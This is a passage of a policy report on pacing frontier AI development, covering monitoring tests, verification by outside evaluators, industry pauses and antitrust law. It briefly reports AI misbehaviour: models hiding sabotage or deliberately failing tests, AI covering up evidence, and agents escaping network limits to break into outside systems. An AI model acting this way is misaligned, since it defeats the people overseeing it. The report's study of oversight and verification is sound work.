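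The company spends six weeks improving its monitors. On day 75 the assessors repeat the test with 300 new tasks, and the monitors catch 294. The true rate is now probably above 95%, so the panel lets the run continue. The next limit is 0.66, which the developer would reach in about three months at the 2026 pace.

Two details would be hard to negotiate. The first is what happens if the panel can't decide. If the stop ends automatically, a company can wait it out, but if it continues indefinitely, two stubborn assessors can impose a ban. A compromise would be to end every stop after 90 days unless the panel publishes its reasons for renewing it. The second is how much the monitoring test proves. A model that hides sabotage because it was told to may be easier to catch than one that does so without instruction. The model being tested might also recognise the test and deliberately make clumsy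 attempts.

### False alarms and missed ones

The test can lead the developer to stop work on a model that would have been safe (a false alarm) or to continue with a dangerous one (a missed alarm). Tightening the standard reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

Suppose 1,000 models reached the limit and 50 of them were beyond their developers' control. No agreement would deal with that many, but the number makes the arithmetic easy. A lenient test stops 70% of the dangerous models and 4% of the safe ones. A medium test stops 90% and 10%, and a strict one 98% and 30%. The table counts each stop as one unit of harm and compares three views of how bad it is to miss a dangerous model.

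| Rule | Stops | Dangerous models missed | Cost if a miss is as bad as 10 stops | As bad as 50 | As bad as 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 50 | 500 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Lenient test | 73 | 15 | 223 | 823 | 7,573 |
| Medium test | 140 | 5 | 190 | 390 | 2,640 |
| Strict test | 334 | 1 | 344 | 384 | 834 |
| Always stop | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The medium test is far better than no test, even though 95 of its 140 stops are false alarms. Members of an agreement should expect most alarms to be false and shouldn't conclude from this that the test is broken. The best test depends on how much harm a miss would do. Someone who expects a miss to look like the Hugging Face incident will prefer the lenient or medium test, while someone who expects a catastrophe will want the strict one, or no further training at all if a miss is bad enough. Better measurement can't settle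 that disagreement, so developers and governments would have to negotiate the standard as well as the test.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on which developers have joined the agreement. If all the leading developers stop at the same limit, the first to reach it loses little ground to the others, and most of the harm falls on people who must wait longer for the model's benefits. But developers outside the agreement keep advancing during a pause. Three false alarms that each caused a 75-day pause would delay members by more than seven months, about equal to the American lead over China by Wang's estimate.

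## Checking whether a company keeps to an agreed limit

The hypothetical agreement works only if a developer admits when its run reaches a loss of 0.70. A company could hide this and keep training, and its rivals would have to guess whether it had reached the limit. In *Racing to Ruin*, that uncertainty makes rivals less likely to stop.

Even an imperfect check can change this. In the assurance game, a company does best by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above one half. Suppose it starts at 40%, and an inspector then reports that the rival is keeping to the limit. If the inspector clears 95% of honest companies and 30% of cheats, the new probability is

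0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 68%

and the company should be careful. If the inspector clears 80% of cheats, the probability only rises to 44%, and the company should still rush. In this example, an inspector who catches about 37% of cheats is just good enough.

### What outsiders would have to see

A company that wanted to break a limit quietly could do it in several places.

| What to check | How a company could hide a breach | Evidence that could reveal it |
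|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Describe a new run as an update to an old model | Records of every large job on the company's chips |
| Unreleased models | Restrict a model to a small team | Internal test scores and the date each model reached staff |
| Allocation of computing power | Label capability research as product work | Job records, compared with what the teams actually did |
| AI's part in research | Have a person approve decisions that AI made | Samples of the agents' logs and interviews with researchers |

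How a company allocates its computing power matters most for plans that shift resources instead of stopping work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers. Without seeing the job records, nobody could tell whether it had moved them.

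Most of this evidence is records the company keeps, and AI agents increasingly work on the systems that hold them. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Without that protection, an honest company could unknowingly pass on a false record.

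### Embedded evaluators

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and wants them to check that a company follows its own safety practices and to report incidents.

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let such evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. METR and three other organisations started their longer assessments at OpenAI in November. Google and Meta had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that is much less than a permanent team. It is unclear whether Google or Meta has gone further.

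Access to a company's systems can reveal problems that the company doesn't know about and so couldn't report in a questionnaire. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI, also successfully.

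Independence is harder to arrange. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and had recently raised commitments of about $71 million. It takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It also needs their permission for access, so a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. A law could remove most of that leverage by requiring every frontier developer to admit an approved evaluator and to give a regulator its reasons before dismissing one.

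The evaluator now has more freedom to publish. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, the company could edit the text. Anthropic could also remove passages from an October review of part of its August Risk Report, or block the review's publication, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it did neither. A veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know how many critical reviews have been blocked. For METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the company could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing information.

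Evaluators who see several rivals' secrets also become a target for thieves. METR gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the staff working on an evaluation see a model's answers (METR, 2026). In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they found an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake and tried to reach internal data through it. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Companies can reasonably cite this risk when they limit evaluators' access, although their own security is imperfect too.

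### What follows a bad finding

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

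A more serious disagreement followed over the August report. Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling in the speed of progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

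METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the review, thinks the company had already met it, and explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

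METR, an outside evaluator, thought Anthropic might have passed its own warning threshold, and the public learned of this nearly four months after the date of the models concerned. METR could publish its view but couldn't order Anthropic to do anything. An agreed limit would need a consequence that doesn't depend on the company's consent, such as a stop that begins when the evaluator reports a breach to a regulator.

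### The comparison with bank supervisors

The American supervisors closest to Amodei's comparison are the examiners whom the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stations inside the largest national banks. The banks must by law open their books to these examiners. They also pay for the supervision through compulsory fees, so they can't punish a strict examiner by withholding money. Senior examiners can't work for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI evaluators would partly address Karpf's worry that they will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

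Bank supervisors can also limit growth. After staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve in February 2018 barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The limit lasted until June 2025. This may be the closest precedent for pacing a single company, since the bank could keep serving its customers but had to satisfy a regulator before expanding.

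Wells Fargo also shows that resident supervisors don't help much if nobody acts on what they hear. The OCC's own review found that its examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of the bank's sales incentives but failed to follow them up properly. The OCC did not fine the bank over its sales practices until 2016.

An AI company's claims are harder to check than a bank's capital, because banking law defines how much capital a bank must hold and accountants have long experience of measuring it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Bank examiners, by contrast, keep their reports confidential and rely on their legal powers. METR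 has no such powers, so it has to rely on publicity.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the most thorough outside check so far of something that a pacing agreement might limit. METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

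The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The figures behind that conclusion vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives most of them, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds the estimate that includes other companies' models.

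| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index, with other methods | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the tests are, which is why other methods give a wider range. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

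The cause is even less certain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if the true speed is twice the old one, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old speed without AI's help. But METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed, with one researcher saying hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own.

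This is good evidence that Anthropic is moving faster, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a precise limit. If an agreement barred companies from progressing at more than twice their earlier rate, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would mean that Anthropic could be well within the limit or far beyond it. The agreement would need a rule for whether such a result counts as a violation. A limit on something countable, such as the number of days researchers must wait before using a new model, would be far easier to check.

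### How competition limits checking

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers, but METR was free to share its main conclusions. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The best evidence that AI development has accelerated often also shows how to accelerate it. Suppose an evaluator found that a new way of organising AI agents had halved the time a company needed to develop a model. That would be very convincing evidence, but if it were published, every rival would learn what to copy. Even from a vague description, they would learn that the approach works. A company that wants to keep its lead will therefore tend to remove the evidence outsiders most need.

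Anthropic's reason for the redactions goes beyond self-interest, because spreading such methods would speed up the whole field, which pacing is meant to prevent. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". An outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction hides a dangerous shortcut or a fact that would embarrass Anthropic.

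How much companies will disclose seems to depend on the subject. METR's pilot with four companies earlier in the year concerned the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without its permission, and the companies redacted almost nothing important to the conclusions. They may be less open about how fast they are developing AI, because that evidence is more useful to competitors.

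One remedy is to let a second evaluator or a government office see the full evidence and state publicly whether it agrees. Another is to let redactions expire. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November may be common knowledge by the following summer. Late publication wouldn't help anyone stop a dangerous run in time, but it would show whether the evaluator's judgment was sound.

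Cotra argues for publishing evidence partly because rivals need it too. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so their researchers mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public reports, which seldom give enough detail to copy those methods. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (July 2026) discussed a much more radical idea from the AI Futures Project, in which any AI researcher could see everyone else's code and experiments. Companies would then have little reason to redact anything, because they would have no secrets left to protect. But they would also lose much of the advantage they compete for, so they are unlikely to agree to this unless governments make them.

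### Figures that companies publish themselves

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work, along with its methods so that other developers could use them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes what they cover:

- how much of the company's AI research and development AI does, including whether it merely collaborates with people or leads the work
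- how well people oversee AI agents, which may hand parts of a job to dozens of other agents
- how the company divides its computing power

Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips and electricity bills are easier to inspect than a researcher's habits, but the share of computing power that counts as research depends on definitions. A company might spend 40% of its computing power on training its next model, 20% on experiments, 30% on customers and 10% on safety. It could report that research takes 60% of the total, or only 20% if it counts the training run as product development. A cap like the 15% that Larsen and Dean propose would require a drastic cut under the first definition and a small one under the second.

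AI's share of research is even harder to compare. If agents complete 90 of a project's 100 tasks and people make the ten decisions that set its direction, one company might report that AI did 90% of the work and another that people led all of it. Figures for speed vary just as much. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures something different. All of these figures could be accurate, but a regulator couldn't tell from them which company was closer to automating its research.

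Such figures are more useful for following one company over time, if its definitions stay the same. An embedded evaluator could check whether they do. To compare companies, someone would have to write common definitions and apply them to the raw records.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can reveal what a company keeps from its evaluators, but they may stay silent if speaking could lose them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

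California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Because of this last requirement, if a company's framework includes a limit on its pace of AI development, an employee who reports a breach of that limit is reporting a violation of the law, but the employee may have much less protection if the limit exists only in an agreement with other companies.

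Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. If 200 employees know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. If only ten know, the chance is 18%. Automated research would weaken this check because a company could run a large project with very few people.

Incident reports have a different weakness. A company can report only what it has noticed, and may be slow to report even that. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki before it disclosed the incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But much of the law's definition of such an incident depends on death or injury, so a break-in like the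 one at Hugging Face may not count.

METR keeps its own collection of incidents, drawn from public documents, its tests and private reports from companies, which may include things the companies wouldn't tell the public (METR 2026, June progress report). However, a company that reports many incidents may have better monitoring than one that reports none, so a regulator who punished companies by the number of reports would encourage them to monitor less carefully.

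## What companies have agreed so far, and what the law allows

Evaluators can check whether companies are complying with a limit only if the companies have accepted one. By December 2026, the leading developers had promised to publish safety policies, share some information and allow outside audits. None had publicly made a binding agreement with a rival to slow down, and such an agreement might be illegal under American competition law.

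### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined later, but neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each company decides what to share, and no outsider checks whether it has held something back.

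The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. This should have been an easy subject, because every member wants to stop distillation. If these companies can't discuss a threat they all face from outsiders, they are unlikely to negotiate a slowdown among themselves.

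More companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and they promised more. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later, including the Chinese developers Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and MiniMax. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

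By METR's count in 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. xAI published a draft in February, missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it, and published the final version in August. Companies that were late or published nothing faced no consequences. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Several signatories later added clauses that let them relax safeguards if a rival goes ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy.

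### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* is not binding, because it only asks the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. It had more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office.

Several of the people who endorsed the statement run AI companies or lead their research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed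 the statement as companies within hours.

The signatories' published comments show that they agree on little else. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, although the statement is addressed to the government.

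Some politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September asked all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify compliance. The letter describes the framework as a stopgap, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

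### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI. The other four were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures, and describes four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it.

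| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The developer | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
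| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | Receive reports from all of the above and ensure that the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

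The administration defends its approach by arguing that the companies understand their models best and that heavier rules would help China. In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argued that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". A few days before the accord, Trump told reporters that the people who wanted brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress. Sacks said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord also has advantages over a law. It took effect in a day, covers training as well as release, and includes companies that disagree sharply about whether to slow down.

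Critics see it as a way to avoid regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had already objected to a voluntary scheme that Trump created in June. He thinks the government needs the power "to block the release of systems" that threaten national security (CGTN, 2026).

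None of the four layers includes a common test, a penalty, or a capability level at which a company must stop. Each company picks its own auditor. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. An internal team like the one in the accord would not have helped if managers had ignored it too, but a board committee that received the same warnings might have.

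The accord probably changes least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already working with METR. It could change more at Meta and SpaceXAI if they appoint auditors with real access. It would be an early sign of compliance if all six companies named their auditors and published the auditors' findings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also try to enforce the promises indirectly. It has long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and it could make the same argument against a company that promised an audit and never arranged one.

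### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice stopped part of its work in 2026 without any agreement with its rivals. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

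OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for its new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its computing is monitored. If monitoring covers a quarter of the total, it adds 5% to the company's computing costs. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

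Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after its own incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and kept its riskier reinforcement learning environments offline for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, dates the first of those moves to April, before the incidents.

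Anthropic and OpenAI held back at about the same time, but separately and without the public knowing. Anthropic's caution in early August could not have encouraged OpenAI to be careful too, unless Anthropic told OpenAI about it privately.

The later pause covered more than the earlier one. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters during a training run and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair.

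OpenAI dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development on 25 September, so the full halt may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI continued its other business, holding its annual developer conference on 29 September and announcing a new personal assistant there. No rival appears to have announced a matching halt.

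The two-week pause in August and the 11-day pause in September total 25 days, about a quarter of a three-month lead. The real loss was smaller, because neither pause stopped all research. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly on its own without giving up its lead. Both followed an accident, though, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She thinks pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, whether by choice or under obligation.

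### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, so OpenAI's pauses raise little legal risk. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, which means a court will condemn them without considering the companies' reasons.

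The difference matters because private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. If a delayed release cost ten million subscribers $20 each, developers who lost the case would owe $600 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has decided not to.

The next table shows how US and EU law would likely treat four agreements. No court has ruled on any of them for frontier AI.

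| What developers agree to do | American law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another how a model escaped its test environment | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Use the same tests for dangerous capabilities | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Usually lawful if the standard is open and fair |
| Delay the release of certain models | Possibly illegal per se | Probably a restriction, but they can try to justify it |
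| Train no model beyond a set capability | Possibly illegal per se | Probably a restriction, and harder to justify |

Sharing a safety finding leaves each company free to compete, but the antitrust risk rises if the same message reveals when the company will release the affected model or what it will charge. Companies had similar worries about sharing information on cyberattacks until 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not prevent it. Congress put that protection into law the following year, but the law covers traditional cybersecurity, not the dangers of AI models themselves. Much sharing about AI is probably already lawful, according to Just Security. But a researcher who finds an urgent flaw has to wait for a lawyer to approve a call to a competitor.

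Common tests are a kind of industry standard, which companies in many fields write together. Standards become a problem when some companies use them to keep others out. In the 1980s, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards meeting with recruits, who voted to keep plastic tubing out of an influential electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the manufacturers immunity from antitrust law. A start-up might make a similar complaint about an AI test that only the richest developers could afford.

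A joint delay is much riskier. If five developers agreed to keep any model that can break into well-defended systems off the market for 60 days, their agreement would in form be a limit on output, however good their reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might condemn this per se, and that safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

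Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI from the engineers' case, because most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developers, whereas the engineers' customers could have paid more for better work. But a company's lawyers have to consider that it could take years of litigation to find out whether a judge agrees.

Legal risk also depends on how the companies set up a pause. In the single-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, each developer would sign a separate contract with the auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He also says that written commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

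An agreement to cap capability restricts innovation, and governments have punished agreements like that before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, but they settled without admitting guilt and promised to stop.

Official encouragement doesn't make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme to raise prices did not give the companies immunity. So neither Trump's signature on the accord nor the letter from New York would protect developers that agreed on a slowdown. A state can protect such an agreement from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies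 do.

### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly bans agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. An agreed cap on AI capability would also limit technical development, but its purpose would be to make products safer.

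The EU gives companies a clearer way to defend such a purpose. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit as well as the savings on electricity bills.

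A promise not to release any model that fails a shared safety test looks a lot like the washing-machine agreement, because companies could still compete with any model that passes. A promise to stop all progress for a year would be much harder to defend, since customers would lose every improvement. The companies would have to judge for themselves whether an agreement was legal, and even with an American exemption, they would risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if the Commission disagreed.

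### The lawsuit against four developers

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They claim the slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' services, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

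The plaintiffs will need more than that, because federal courts since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) have dismissed complaints that allege only that competitors behaved alike, without facts that suggest an agreement. The August pauses weren't even very alike, since they covered different work and Anthropic was publicly denying that it needed a pause when OpenAI announced its own.

A company can face legal action over an offer to coordinate before anyone accepts it. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An offer about safety is very different from an offer about prices, and the FTC may never object to it. Lawyers will still advise executives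 to say less about coordination, which makes it harder to arrange.

### Proposed exemptions

Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Companies would learn from new guidelines how the federal government intends to enforce antitrust law, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

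Congress could go further. In June, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that coordinating to reduce AI security risks, including by delaying models, "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. Latta, Representative George Whitesides, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks followed with a bipartisan bill on 23 July. Schiff's office, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes the bill's protection as an affirmative defence, so companies would have to prove they qualified for it.

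The bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, distillation or theft by China and three other countries, loss of human oversight, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies would have to show that they acted in good faith and only to reduce such a risk. They would also have to limit how they used one another's information and notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. A court could stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger, even if the companies meant well.

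The bill might protect the hypothetical agreement described earlier, since its monitoring test concerns human oversight. The hardest condition to meet would be the word "only", because a slowdown would also save the companies money on research. They could lose the defence if someone welcomed those savings in even a single email.

Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, write in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely with these safeguards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration dismissed companies' request for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown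 as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Others think the law already gives companies enough freedom. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that it leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the same question to a panel of contributors in November. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would require the president's support.

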